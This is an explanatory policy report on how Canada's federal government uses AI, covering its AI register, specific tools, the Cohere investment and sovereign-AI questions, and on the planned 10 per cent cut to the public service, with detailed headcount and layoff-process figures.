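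Britain also started its service as a small new team with strong political backing, whereas Canada is merging four organisations. Pichette has to combine their staff, budgets, contracts and job classifications while Parliament is still considering the law and departments are asking for help with AI. Such mergers absorb managers' attention for a year or more, and the government wants its smaller workforce in place by March 2029.

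Shared Services Canada, the largest part of the new organisation, is also shrinking. The government plans to eliminate 448 non-executive and 29 executive positions there, about 5 per cent of its 9,183 people, according to the official table of 14 October 2026. A well-run agency could probably absorb that if it chose the cuts carefully. But 1,339 employees and executives, about one in seven, have received notices that the cuts may affect them, because departments usually notify more people than they intend to let go. Engineers who understand the oldest systems are often close to retirement, and those with current skills can find other jobs. Either group could leave before the agency has decided whom it wants to keep, and Phoenix showed how expensive it is to lose experienced staff before the replacement system works.

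## Which AI tools do departments use, and who supplies them?

Federal departments were already using or developing more than 400 AI systems when Digital Transformation Canada opened in September 2026. They built slightly more of these than they bought, and Microsoft was the largest outside supplier. Most of the tools help public servants with internal work, though some influence which visa applicants get a quick answer or which air cargo is selected for further review. The government wants Canadian companies to supply more of this technology and has agreed to buy a stake in one, Cohere.

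### What the AI register covers

Shafqat Ali, the president of the Treasury Board, published the government's first public AI register on 28 November 2025. It covers 42 organisations (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries. The percentages in this table come from that paper, and the numbers of systems are calculated from them.

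| Type of system | Share of the register | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| In development | 44% | 180 |
| In production, meaning regular use | 39% | 160 |
| Built in-house | 43.3% | 177 |
| Supplied by an outside company | 38.1% | 156 |
| Based on open-source development | 6.1% | 25 |
| Designed for federal employees | 86.3% | 353 |
| Uses personal information | 21.4% | 88 |

The commonly cited figure of "over 400 systems" is about two and a half times the number in regular use. Some of the systems not in regular use were small trials. The Department of Justice, for example, was comparing AI legal research products from Westlaw and Lexis with its lawyers' usual methods.

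Microsoft supplied 46 systems, or about three in ten of those from outside companies. A few organisations account for most of the systems in the register, including the industry department, the National Research Council, Statistics Canada, Global Affairs Canada, Employment and Social Development Canada, and the Canada School of Public Service, which trains federal employees. The school deals with 33 suppliers.

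These counts are a poor measure of importance. A search tool for twenty researchers counts the same as a system that sorts applications from millions of people. Several departments have also adopted or adapted the same chat assistant, so there may be fewer distinct products than entries.

The register also has gaps. It excludes AI inside low-risk commercial products, such as virtual assistants and spell checkers, so an employee could use AI in office software every day without it appearing in the register. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations are listed. About a quarter of the entries do not specify what data the system uses, and the Government of Canada (2025) acknowledges that some entries are incomplete.

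Das and colleagues criticise the absence from the AI register of Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications in bulk. The immigration department has long maintained that Chinook only displays information from applications in a spreadsheet and contains no AI. If so, the department was right to leave it out. But applicants may still want to know what software shaped a refusal, whether or not it counts as AI.

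The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat is due to publish a second version by the end of 2026, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, and reported "substantial progress" in June. It has promised details on how developers trained each model, how departments check its quality and how they measure success. The Secretariat says it consulted the public online from January to March. Success measures would be the most useful addition, because the government has so far published far more about what its tools do than about how often they are wrong.

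### How individual tools work

CANChat is a general chat assistant for public servants. Shared Services Canada developed it as an alternative to commercial products. Other users include Library and Archives Canada and the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. An employee types a question or pastes in a document, and a large language model produces a draft, summary or answer by predicting likely sequences of words. The employee has to check the result before using it. According to the Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027*, CANChat keeps all data in Canada and does not use employees' prompts to train its AI.

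Those protections are the main reason to have an in-house tool, since public servants who lack an approved assistant may paste government documents into a public one. The protections don't improve the tool's answers, however. A summary of a long report can omit an important exception, and an employee who hasn't read the report is unlikely to notice.

GCTranslate is a narrower tool that instantly translates text employees submit in English or French. It began as a pilot at the Translation Bureau, the government's translation service, and went into wider use in September 2025. The bureau planned to train the model on its archive of 8 billion words so that it would use federal terminology and Canadian French. The pilot was for "low-risk and low-value documents", which should mean internal emails and working notes. Benefit rules and safety notices still need a professional translator, because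 both language versions of a federal law have equal force and the public relies on both versions of other government documents.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat told ministers in June 2026 that GCTranslate was already making translation faster and more accurate, but gave no measurements. Useful measurements would include the share of sentences that translators have to correct and the number of errors that change the meaning.

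The immigration department's sorting models affect the public far more directly. The department began using them in 2018 for online visitor visa applications from China and India, and later extended them to other countries and programs. Applications go through a system that combines officers' rules with patterns from past decisions. If a case looks routine, the system can find the applicant eligible without an officer's assessment. An officer still checks for security, criminal and other grounds for keeping the person out, and makes the final decision. The system does not refuse anyone, and more complex applications go to an officer for a full assessment.

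These models have sped up more than 7 million routine cases, according to the Government of Canada. That is by far the largest figure in the strategy for any tool that deals with individual applicants, but it measures volume. To judge accuracy, the department would need to have officers assess a random sample of the automatic approvals without knowing the model's answer, and publish how often they disagreed with it. The design guards against a computer wrongly refusing someone, but it can still cause unfair delays. If the model learned from past decisions that were harder on some groups, their members will more often miss the fast stream and wait longer, even if an officer eventually approves them. The federal rules on automated decisions cover this kind of system.

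Transport Canada uses AI to score risk in air cargo. Before a plane leaves for Canada, the carrier sends details of each shipment, such as the sender, recipient and contents. The model flags shipments with combinations of details that suggest explosives or another threat. An official can then ask for more information, require extra screening or stop the cargo from being loaded. The department now screens ten times as many shipments an hour, and coverage has risen from 6 to 100 per cent of flights. In this case AI allowed the government to do work that it mostly hadn't been doing, rather than replacing the people who did it.

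Risk scores are easy to misread because real threats are rare. Suppose 10 shipments in a million are dangerous, and a model catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless shipments. Officials would get about 1,009 flags, of which nine would be real. That is an excellent result for cargo, where a false alarm leads to an inspection and a delay. The same error rates would be much harder to defend in a search for benefit fraud if officials stopped payments before checking the flags.

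The border agency's name-matching software compares a traveller's name with several databases, allows for different spellings, and gives officers a ranked list of possible matches. It draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues point out that the register contains almost nothing on how officers review the matches. For a traveller with a common name, that review is the main protection against being mistaken for someone else.

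The agriculture department has a chatbot for the public called AgPal Chat. A farmer describes a need, such as help paying for new irrigation equipment. The chatbot searches information on more than 400 federal, provincial, territorial and municipal programs and writes an answer pointing to the relevant ones. No official sees the answer before the farmer does, so a mistake may lead the farmer to miss a deadline or not apply. The risk is tolerable because officials still decide on any application. The risk is greater with the tax agency's chatbot because a wrong answer about taxes can lead to a penalty.

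Other tools deal with backlogs. Employment and Social Development Canada uses machine learning to find Employment Insurance claims that a recalculation would not change, so that staff can focus on the rest. At the centre that runs the Phoenix pay system, a virtual assistant automates routine steps for advisers working through old pay cases. These tools handle large numbers of similar cases, and staff can check the results against a known correct answer. That makes them better candidates for expansion than a general assistant whose benefits depend on how each employee uses it.

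### The public-service strategy and "AI for All"

The government published its AI strategy for the federal public service in March 2025, eight months before the register. The strategy has four priorities: a central source of expertise, clearer rules, training and recruitment, and public engagement and transparency. The central team is meant to help departments choose projects, prepare their data and decide whether to build or buy tools. GCTranslate was the strategy's first "lighthouse" project, a test of whether the government could take one department's tool and spread it to the rest.

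Each department must also name three areas where AI could solve a problem, and consider AI before "defaulting to traditional IT or HR approaches". This means managers should look at AI before they ask to hire. Yet Ginette Petitpas Taylor, then president of the Treasury Board, wrote in the foreword that AI is "simply a tool, not a replacement for public servants". The two statements were compatible in March 2025, when AI could have absorbed growing demand for services, but they have been harder to reconcile since November 2025, when the government set a target for a smaller workforce.

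The strategy's weakest point is staffing. When the government wrote it, 30 per cent of federal digital jobs were vacant, which led to what it called "a costly dependence on external contractors". It planned to respond with training, faster recruitment and partnerships with universities. The National Research Council has more than 110 AI specialists and can help some departments, but it cannot staff projects across the government.

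The national strategy, "AI for All", followed on 4 June 2026 and covers the whole economy. It sets out plans for the next 10 years (Aldane, 2026, *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*). Two of its six pillars are building a "Canadian sovereign AI foundation" and scaling "Canadian AI champions" (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). Under the strategy, the public service is to be one of the main adopters of AI, alongside business, and an early customer for Canadian companies.

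The 2025 strategy mentioned Canadian suppliers only briefly, with a promise to support them "where possible". The new strategy puts more weight on government purchasing. Digital Watch's *Canada launches AI for All national strategy* lists "strategic public procurement" among the strategy's measures, along with a public supercomputer and investment in Canadian-controlled cloud services. A summary by Immigration2Canada, a site mainly about immigration, describes government as a "strategic anchor customer". An anchor customer's large, reliable orders help a young company raise money, hire staff and win other clients.

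The strategy was vaguer about how departments would do this buying. *New national AI strategy promises more use of the technology* (Andrews, 2026) reported that the strategy promised to speed up federal AI purchases through the Office of Digital Transformation but gave no launch date for the office or details of how it would work. Digital Transformation Canada has since filled that gap on paper, but a better test will be whether a small Canadian company can now win a federal contract in weeks instead of a year or more.

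### The "made-in-Canada" tool

Budget 2025 promised a "made-in-Canada" AI tool for use across departments. Shared Services Canada was to develop it with National Defence and the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, and to work with Canadian AI companies. The involvement of the two security organisations suggests that the government wanted a tool it could trust with more sensitive material than it would give an ordinary chatbot.

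There is little public evidence of progress on the made-in-Canada tool. In its June 2026 briefing on AI in the public service, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described GCTranslate and projects in benefits, immigration and access to information, but did not mention the tool. The briefing was meant to showcase such work, and seven months after the budget, ministers had no finished product to include. The omission does not prove the project has stalled, because the Secretariat was not building the tool.

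CANChat is the obvious starting point, since Shared Services Canada already runs it and several departments know it. The hard part would be expanding it from a pilot to more than 300,000 people. The agency would need enough computing power for busy periods, staff to answer questions, and a way to keep employees from seeing files they aren't allowed to open. It would also need to adopt better models regularly, because an assistant that was good in 2025 will seem poor to anyone who uses a current commercial product at home.

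### Cohere: the agreement, the stake and the owners

Cohere develops language models and sells them to businesses and governments. In August 2025, the federal government signed a memorandum of understanding with the company to look for ways to use its AI in the public service. The memorandum is a statement of intent and did not oblige departments to buy anything.

The government has committed much more money as an investor. In December 2024 it promised Cohere up to $240 million towards computing capacity in Canada. The equity investment of up to $1.6 billion, which Carney announced on 29 October 2026, will come in stages. In return, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere must:

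- add 1,000 or more technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
- set aside $1.7 billion or more for new Canadian computing capacity by the same year;
- remain incorporated in Canada and keep its Canadian headquarters;
- invest in research partnerships and opportunities for students and recent graduates;
- keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

None of these commitments gives departments a lower price, guaranteed service or a copy of the model to keep if the relationship ends. The government could still negotiate such terms in a purchase contract, but it had more bargaining power before it agreed to invest. The staged payments give it some leverage over the jobs and infrastructure until it makes the last payment.

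Canada will be one of many owners of Cohere. The company has more than 60 investors and a valuation of $36 billion, according to *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026). At that valuation, Ottawa's $1.6 billion would buy a little over 4 per cent of the company. Other major investors include the American chipmaker Nvidia, the venture arm of the Canadian telecom company Bell, and Germany's Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The federal money is part of a funding round that could reach $7 billion, according to *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026).

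In September, Cohere signed an agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, subject to regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). By the end of October, the deal was in its final steps, and Cohere had also bought Aisle, a Czech cyber security company (Rieger, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*). Schwarz Group will invest €500 million and supply computing power through its own cloud business, according to a Chinese financial news report (CFi.CN, 2026, *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场*).

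These links have advantages for Canada. A company with customers on two continents is less likely to depend on one government's orders, and Germany has its own reasons to want an alternative to American suppliers. But a second headquarters also gives a second government a claim on the company's jobs and research, and on its loyalty in a crisis. Cohere (2026) has promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Their value will depend on who can enforce them and how they apply when Canadian and German interests differ.

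Cohere has been signing up partners that could help it reach government clients. It is working with OpenText, a Canadian company whose document management software many organisations use, on AI for governments and regulated industries (TechNX, *OpenText, Cohere to bring AI to governments, regulated industries*, 2026). Its alliance with the consulting firm PwC is due to launch first in Canada (Stan, *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*, 2026). Departments may therefore get Cohere's models as part of a larger product or consulting project, without choosing the company directly.

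### Four meanings of sovereign AI

Politicians and companies use "sovereign AI" for at least four different things: data stored in Canada, data beyond the reach of foreign law, a Canadian-owned model, and a service that no foreigner can switch off. A service often meets some of these definitions but not others. For example, a department might use a model from Cohere, a Canadian company, on an American company's cloud in a Canadian data centre. Such an arrangement would be realistic, since Cohere planned to use its earlier federal support to buy capacity in a Canadian data centre run by CoreWeave, an American cloud company.

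The arrangement meets the sovereignty test for storage because the department can require the cloud company to keep files, prompts and backups in Canada, and can check the contract and the technical settings. Suppliers advertise this kind of sovereignty most because it is the easiest to buy.

Under the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can require companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if the data is stored in Canada. In a paper on cloud computing several years ago, the Treasury Board Secretariat accepted that Canada cannot have full sovereignty over data held by a provider subject to foreign law. Encryption helps protect stored files if only the department has the keys, but it helps less while a model is working, because the model normally has to process readable text. A Canadian supplier with American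 offices may also be subject to US court orders for data it holds.

The model passes on ownership with reservations, because Cohere owns its models and Canada will own a small part of Cohere, but the department has only a licence. European lawmakers put more emphasis on ownership, and the European Union's cloud legislation defines sovereignty by EU ownership and control, according to Stan. If Canada adopted a similar definition, a company with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin might have to count as domestic in both Canada and the EU.

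The arrangement also fails to give the Canadian government control over whether the service is shut off. The cloud company could suspend it over a dispute, or the U.S. government could order a suspension through sanctions or export controls. After the United States sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in 2025, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself.

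| | Canadian model on an American company's cloud in Canada | American model on the same cloud | Canadian model on government-run servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the data? | Canada | Canada | Canada |
| Whose law can reach it? | Canada's and the United States' | Canada's and the United States' | Mainly Canada's |
| Who owns the model? | A Canadian company | An American company | A Canadian company |
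| Who can switch it off? | The cloud company, the model's supplier or Washington | The cloud company, the model's supplier or Washington | Mainly the government |

Swapping an American model for a Canadian one on the same cloud therefore changes only the third row. Moving a Canadian model to the government's own servers changes more. Cohere already offers to install its products on a customer's premises or in an isolated private cloud, although the department would have to pay for the equipment and staff. A cheaper precaution is to keep a copy of the model and the right to use it elsewhere, so the department could stay on an American cloud in normal times and move if it had to.

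Das and colleagues go further, arguing that dependence on foreign technology undermines Canada's claims to sovereignty altogether. They cite a "fully sovereign AI factory" in Canada that runs on Nvidia chips and American computing equipment. They are right that the label is exaggerated, but depending on foreign chips is different from depending on a foreign cloud service. Chips already in Canadian data centres would keep working for years if the United States stopped exports, whereas a cloud service could stop the same day if the United States ordered the company to cut off a customer.

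### The case for and against buying Canadian

The best reason for departments to buy Canadian AI is to have more control over it, provided that the contract gives them that control. A company that depends on its home government's goodwill is more likely to install a model on federal servers, explain how it works and adapt it to French as well as English. This advantage matters most for sensitive work, such as tax files and security screening, and little for a chatbot that answers questions from a public website.

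The industrial argument is that Canada has often paid for AI research, but the companies and profits have gone elsewhere. *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) reports that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, defends equity stakes as part of a strategy to keep AI champions in the country. Federal orders could also help keep them there. CFi.CN reported that Cohere's annual recurring revenue is about US$240 million, or roughly C$330 million. A contract worth C$20 million a year, a tenth of the Government Transformation Fund's average yearly spending, would add about 6 per cent to that revenue and give foreign governments a reason to take the company seriously.

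Price is harder to judge, because Microsoft can add AI to office software that departments already pay for. The extra charge may look small beside the cost of buying a separate Canadian product, connecting it to existing files and training staff to use it. But once employees depend on the bundled product, the department has weak bargaining power when the supplier raises the price.

Cohere wants to rival OpenAI and Anthropic, but their best models are more capable than any it sells. For translation, document search or routine summaries, a weaker model may be good enough and cheaper to run. The gap matters more for programming, complex analysis and tasks that an AI agent carries out over many steps. A department that cuts staff because it expects AI to do such work would find it hard to manage with a weaker model.

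Buying Canadian could also replace dependence on Microsoft with dependence on Cohere. The government would be the company's shareholder, customer and regulator. A minister who has put $1.6 billion into Cohere will find it awkward if departments prefer a competitor, and officials will know this without being told. Smaller Canadian firms could also lose out. Canada's trade agreements offer only partial protection, since they require open competition for many large contracts but allow exceptions for national security.

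Kervin (2026) reported in *Support for Canadian AI is already part of public-sector policies* that 76 per cent of public servants in a KPMG survey said their organisation's policy favours buying AI from Canadian firms whenever possible. "Whenever possible" allows many exceptions, and Microsoft's place in the register suggests that the preference has had little effect against a product already installed on public servants' computers.

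A sensible purchasing policy would set requirements for each job before considering the supplier's nationality. For sensitive data, departments could require control over the servers and a copy of the model. For other work, they could hold open competitions, test the products on real federal documents in both languages, and keep contracts short enough that they could switch suppliers. Cohere would probably win some of those contracts. Departments could also build more tools themselves, as they did for more than 40% of the entries in the register, but that requires engineers, and Shared Services Canada is cutting jobs.

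## How is the public service being cut by 10 per cent, and is it on track?

The federal public service is shrinking faster than the government's target requires. The government aims to go from 367,772 employees in March 2024 to about 330,000 in March 2029, and it made 60 per cent of that reduction in the first two years. The remaining cuts will affect permanent staff more. So far, about two-thirds of the lost jobs were fixed-term, casual or student jobs, and the spending review behind the job notices began to reduce budgets only in April 2026.

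### The headcount since 2024

| 31 March | Federal public servants | Change | Share of the planned cut completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 367,772 | | 0% |
| 2025 | 357,965 | −9,807 in a year | 26% |
| 2026 | 345,282 | −12,683 in a year | 60% |
| 2029 (target) | about 330,000 | about −5,100 a year for three years | 100% |

Pringle quotes the 2026 budget as saying the cuts are "on track", and they are, if anything, ahead of schedule. The full reduction is about 37,800 people. At an even pace, the government would have cut about 15,100 by March 2026, but it had cut 22,490. It can cut the remaining 15,300 or so on schedule at 40 per cent of the latest year's pace. If it kept up the latest year's full pace, it would reach its target of 330,000 people in the middle of 2027.

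The Parliamentary Budget Officer estimated that there were 344,970 federal employees in the second quarter of 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Federal public service has lost 23,000 staffers in two years* (2026). That is only about 300 below the March count, but it is weak evidence that the decline has stalled, because the two figures come from different sources, departments hire students for the summer, and most people who took early retirement this year had not yet left. The March 2027 count will be a much better guide.

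The totals also understate the cuts outside defence, because defence grew. CTV News' *Size of federal public service drops by 12,600 jobs* (2026) reported that the civilian staff of National Defence grew by about 2,700 in the year to March 2026, and the Communications Security Establishment by about 340. The net loss of 12,700 people therefore includes a loss of some 15,700 from the rest of the public service. If National Defence keeps hiring at that rate until 2029, other organisations will have to lose about 23,400 people, rather than 15,300, to meet the target.

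### What the spending review requires

The Comprehensive Expenditure Review began in the summer of 2025, when the finance minister and the president of the Treasury Board told their cabinet colleagues to find savings. The targets are 7.5 per cent in 2026-27, 10 per cent in 2027-28 and 15 per cent in 2028-29 (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Each target is the total saving for that year, so a department that saves 7.5 per cent in the first year needs only another 2.5 percentage points in the second.

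For example, FINTRAC, the federal agency that tracks money laundering, plans to save $3.289 million in the first year, $4.385 million in the second and $6.578 million in the third, according to the Government of Canada. Those amounts are 7.5, 10 and 15 per cent of a base of about $43.9 million.

National Defence, the RCMP, the border agency and the two intelligence agencies have a target of only 2 per cent. Job cuts vary even more than the targets. BNN Bloomberg's *Here's where 15,000 federal public service jobs will be cut* lists the cuts in each department's plan, in full-time equivalents. As a share of staff in March 2025, they come to 22 per cent at Public Safety Canada, 16 per cent at Statistics Canada and 14 per cent at Natural Resources Canada. Employment and Social Development Canada plans to cut 4 per cent and the border agency about 1 per cent, while National Defence expects no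 job losses from the review.

Part of the reason is that departments can save money without cutting staff. Global Affairs Canada can reduce foreign aid, for example, but Statistics Canada spends most of its budget on staff. Across the government, job cuts account for a small part of the savings. The average full-time salary was $98,153 in 2023, according to CFJC Today's *Public service shrinks by nearly 10,000, with tax, immigration hit the hardest* (2025). At that salary, cutting the 16,000 full-time equivalents planned in the review would save about $1.6 billion a year, or 12 per cent of the $13 billion target. Even if pensions and other benefits add 50 per cent to that amount, the share is under a fifth.

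In some departments, the end of temporary funding will remove more jobs than the review. The immigration department plans to lose 318 full-time equivalents to the review and 1,440 overall. Public Services and Procurement Canada plans to lose 1,793 to the review and 4,520 overall, largely because funding to run the Phoenix pay system and clear its backlog is ending. The government could renew that funding if the backlog remains, so these additional reductions are less certain.

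The government is also cutting 1,000 executive positions over two years, just over a tenth of the total. It expects to eliminate 650 through the review and 350 through attrition and early retirement. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat argues that the number of executives has grown faster than the number of employees since 2018, leaving the public service "top-heavy". The unions agree on this point. Sharon DeSousa, PSAC's national president, complained before the 2025 budget that the executive ranks had grown by 185 in a year when the public service lost 10,000 jobs.

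### Why 40,000, 28,000 and 16,000 can all be correct

News reports and official documents give several figures for the size of the cut. They differ because they have different starting dates or units.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 40,000 | The fall in headcount from March 2024 to March 2029, rounded up from 37,772 |
| 28,000 | The part of that fall that remained after March 2025 |
| 16,000 | Full-time equivalents that the review is to remove over three years from April 2026 |
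| 12,000 | The rest of the 28,000, through attrition and early retirement |
| 14,908 | Full-time equivalents that 55 departments listed in their own plans for the review |
| 18,809 | Positions, some of them vacant, that the larger core departments had decided to eliminate by October 2026 |

The 40,000 includes the 28,000, which includes the 16,000 and the 12,000. Adding the 28,000 or the 40,000 to any of the other figures counts some jobs twice. The departments' total falls short of 16,000 partly because several of them, including Parks Canada and Indigenous Services Canada, had not yet given a number.

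By March 2026, the public service had shrunk by 12,700 of the planned 28,000. This is slightly more than the government had expected from attrition and early retirement over the whole period, and it happened before anyone could apply for the new early retirement program. The review is supposed to remove about 16,000 people, slightly more than the remaining 15,300. If it does, the government will meet its target even if departments replace everyone else who leaves.

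### From the first notice to departure

To lay off permanent employees in the core public administration, a department must follow the workforce adjustment process in their collective agreements. It usually starts this process only after it has considered ending fixed-term contracts, casual work and student jobs.

Suppose a department has 12 permanent analysts in one unit, all in the same job group and level, and wants to keep eight. It sends all 12 a letter saying they are "affected", which means it may no longer need their services, but nobody loses a job at this stage.

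Because the unit has at least five such employees, the department must next give them at least 30 days to volunteer to leave. If four analysts volunteer, they leave with a package and the other eight stay. If six volunteer, the department accepts the four with the most seniority.

If only one analyst volunteers, the department still has three positions to cut. It assesses the other 11 against the requirements of the remaining work and picks eight to keep. Officials call this step Selection of Employees for Retention or Lay Off, or SERLO.

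The three analysts it does not pick may get a guarantee of a reasonable job offer at the same level elsewhere in the core public administration. If the department cannot give that guarantee, each of them has 120 days to choose one of these options:

- Option A: 12 months of priority for other public service jobs, followed by a layoff if no job turns up.
- Option B: a lump sum in exchange for resigning.
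- Option C(i): the lump sum and an education allowance.
- Option C(ii): the lump sum, the education allowance and up to two years of leave without pay.

By 14 October 2026, departments had offered voluntary departure to 19,274 people, according to the Government of Canada. Of these, 2,763 had volunteered and departments had accepted 2,555. Another 3,159 people had entered a selection process, in which departments had kept 1,120 and rejected 479, while 1,560 were still waiting for a result. About 30 per cent of those with a result lost their positions.

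A total of 4,854 employees had chosen an option. Most, 3,023, took the lump sum alone. Another 1,301 took one of the education options. Only 530 chose the year of priority for another federal job, probably because most of the departments that might hire them are also cutting jobs.

At most about 2,300 of the 4,854 had not volunteered to leave. This limit is approximate because departments are at different stages and their figures do not match perfectly. The figures cover only permanent employees of the core public administration, so they exclude fixed-term employees whose contracts run out, who have none of these options.

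Executives go through a shorter process called career transition. They can leave the core public administration or look for another position in it.

### Why more people get notices than leave

The same official table lists 17,977 non-executive and 832 executive positions that departments intend to eliminate. Of the non-executive positions, 9,643 had an employee in workforce adjustment. The other 8,334 were vacant, or departments expected them to become vacant through attrition. Employment and Social Development Canada has the largest gap between the two figures, with 5,313 positions to eliminate but only 931 in workforce adjustment.

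Yet departments had sent notices to 25,368 employees and 1,146 executives, or about 2.6 notices for each filled position they planned to cut. In the example above, the department had to notify 12 analysts to remove four because it did not yet know who would volunteer to leave or whom it would keep. The rules allow voluntary departure programs only after employees receive notices.

The ratio of notices to positions is much higher where many people do similar work. Statistics Canada sent notices to 3,274 employees for 764 positions, and Global Affairs Canada sent them to 3,295 employees for 483. Health Canada sent about two notices for each position. Departments can also withdraw a planned cut when someone retires or moves to another job.

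A headline about 26,000 notices therefore overstates how many people will lose their jobs through workforce adjustment. But the notices also harm people who keep their jobs. At Global Affairs Canada, roughly six out of seven people who received one were never going to lose their positions, yet they may have spent months putting off a mortgage or applying for work elsewhere.

### Early retirement

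The government's other main tool is the Early Retirement Incentive, which lets federal employees retire early without the usual pension reduction. That reduction is a permanent 5 per cent for each year they leave early, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Applications now open for the Early Retirement Incentive Program* (2026). Someone who has earned a pension of $40,000 a year and leaves five years early would normally get $30,000. Under the incentive, they get the full $40,000, though five more years of work would have earned them a larger pension.

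Employees who joined the pension plan before 2013 could apply from the age of 50, and those who joined later from 55. Both groups needed at least ten years of federal employment and two years of pensionable service. The head of each department had to confirm that it needed to reduce its workforce, that services to Canadians would continue and that it could meet its operational needs. People entitled to a workforce adjustment package could not also take the incentive, though they may avoid the pension penalty under a separate rule.

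The government wrote to about 69,000 people who might qualify for early retirement. By the deadline of 24 July 2026, it had received 10,006 applications, and by 1 September it had approved 9,346 and refused 69, according to CTV News' *9000 federal public servants approved for early retirement*. About one in seven people who received a letter applied. *These federal departments have the highest number of applications for early retirement* (Pringle, 2026) reports that four departments accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the applications.

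The low refusal rate is good for employees but leaves some doubt about whether the second and third conditions are being met. A department head who approves nearly everyone lets employees decide which jobs become vacant. Some will be jobs the department would have cut anyway, but others may have to be filled again, in which case the government pays for an early pension without saving a salary.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat puts the program's net cost at $1.5 billion over five years, with ongoing savings of $82 million a year. The savings figure must exclude most of the salaries involved, because 9,400 employees with average salaries together earn more than $900 million a year. Whether the program saves more than it costs depends mostly on how many of the jobs stay empty.

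Approved employees must retire by 20 January 2027, so nearly all these departures will come between the March 2026 and March 2027 counts. If all 9,346 people leave and are not replaced, and departments replace everyone else who leaves, the March 2027 count will be about 335,900. The government would then have two years to reduce the count by another 5,900.

Departments will use many of those retirements to carry out the review, so the retirements should not be added to the review's 16,000. But they make it very likely that the government will reach 330,000 on time. The main risks to the target are new hiring, especially in defence, and a decision to extend programs whose funding is about to end.

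### Who has borne the losses

In the first year, all the losses were among people without permanent jobs. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Population of the federal public service by tenure* records 7,992 fewer fixed-term employees in March 2025 than a year earlier, 2,780 fewer casual workers and 1,750 fewer students. The number of permanent employees rose by 2,741.

Permanent staff numbers fell in the second year. The Parliamentary Budget Officer's figures, which run to the second quarter of 2026, show a two-year loss of about 7,900 permanent employees and 9,800 on fixed terms. Since the number of permanent employees had grown in the first year, it must have fallen by roughly 10,000 after that. Fixed-term employees still accounted for 41 per cent of the two-year losses, though they were 13 per cent of the workforce in 2024.

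Young people were the most affected at first. CFJC Today reported that more than three-quarters of those who left in the year to March 2025 were under 35. The largest losses were 4,413 people aged 25 to 29 and 3,354 aged 20 to 24. These appear to be net changes in each age group, so hiring fewer graduates would have the same effect on the figures as letting young employees go. David McLaughlin, a former head of the Institute on Governance, called term employees and younger staff the "easiest, cheapest employees to let go". But he warned that the government was losing people who might have changed how it works.

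The early retirements will shift the losses towards older employees. They won't necessarily create openings for young people, because the program is meant to shrink the workforce. People outside government seem to have drawn that conclusion, since applications for federal jobs fell by almost 30 per cent last year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Applications for federal public service jobs drop by almost 30 per cent* (2026).

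The Canada Revenue Agency lost 10,381 people in two years. It had 16 per cent of federal public servants at the peak but accounts for 46 per cent of the reduction so far. Employment and Social Development Canada lost more than 3,600 people in the second year, and the immigration department lost 1,944 in the first. All three had expanded during the pandemic, so part of the decline reverses that growth.

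The losses have also shifted towards the Ottawa-Gatineau area. In the first year, the area had 42 per cent of federal jobs but only 16 per cent of the losses, about 1,500. In the second, it had 62 per cent of the losses, about 7,800. Over both years, its share of the losses almost exactly matches its share of the workforce. When the 2025 budget came out, the economist David Macdonald expected the area to lose about 14,000 full-time equivalents between 2024 and 2028. By March 2026, it had lost about 9,400 employees, measured by headcount rather than full-time equivalents.

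### The election promise and the government's answer

Carney promised "capping, not cutting" the public service during the April 2025 election campaign, according to CFJC Today's *Budget pledges to cut 40,000 jobs from public service by 2029* (2025). His party also pledged to rely on attrition, but the budget seven months later went beyond that.

Ministers now say they will manage reductions through attrition and voluntary departures "to the greatest extent possible". The script prepared for them in June 2026 uses that phrase in response to the question of whether the government is laying off employees, without answering yes or no.

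The government broke its promise on both the size of the public service and the method of reducing it. A cap at the March 2025 level would have left about 358,000 people, some 28,000 more than the target. Relying on attrition alone would not have required the selection processes in which 479 people have lost their positions. The government can still fairly argue that it has forced out few permanent employees so far. It waived the pension penalty for thousands of people, and most of those who entered a selection process and got a result kept their jobs.

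### How this compares with 2012 and the 1990s

The planned cut is larger than those under Stephen Harper's Conservative government, as Bea Bruske, the president of the Canadian Labour Congress, has said. After Harper's 2012 budget, the public service fell from 278,092 people in March 2012 to 257,034 in March 2015, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. That was a loss of about 21,000 people, or 7.6 per cent, compared with a planned 10.3 per cent this time.

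Harper's government cut faster, however. It made nearly three-quarters of the reduction in the first year, when the workforce shrank by 5.5 per cent. The largest yearly fall in the current round is 3.5 per cent. A slower reduction gives departments more time to use retirements and to move people into vacant jobs, but it keeps employees uncertain for longer.

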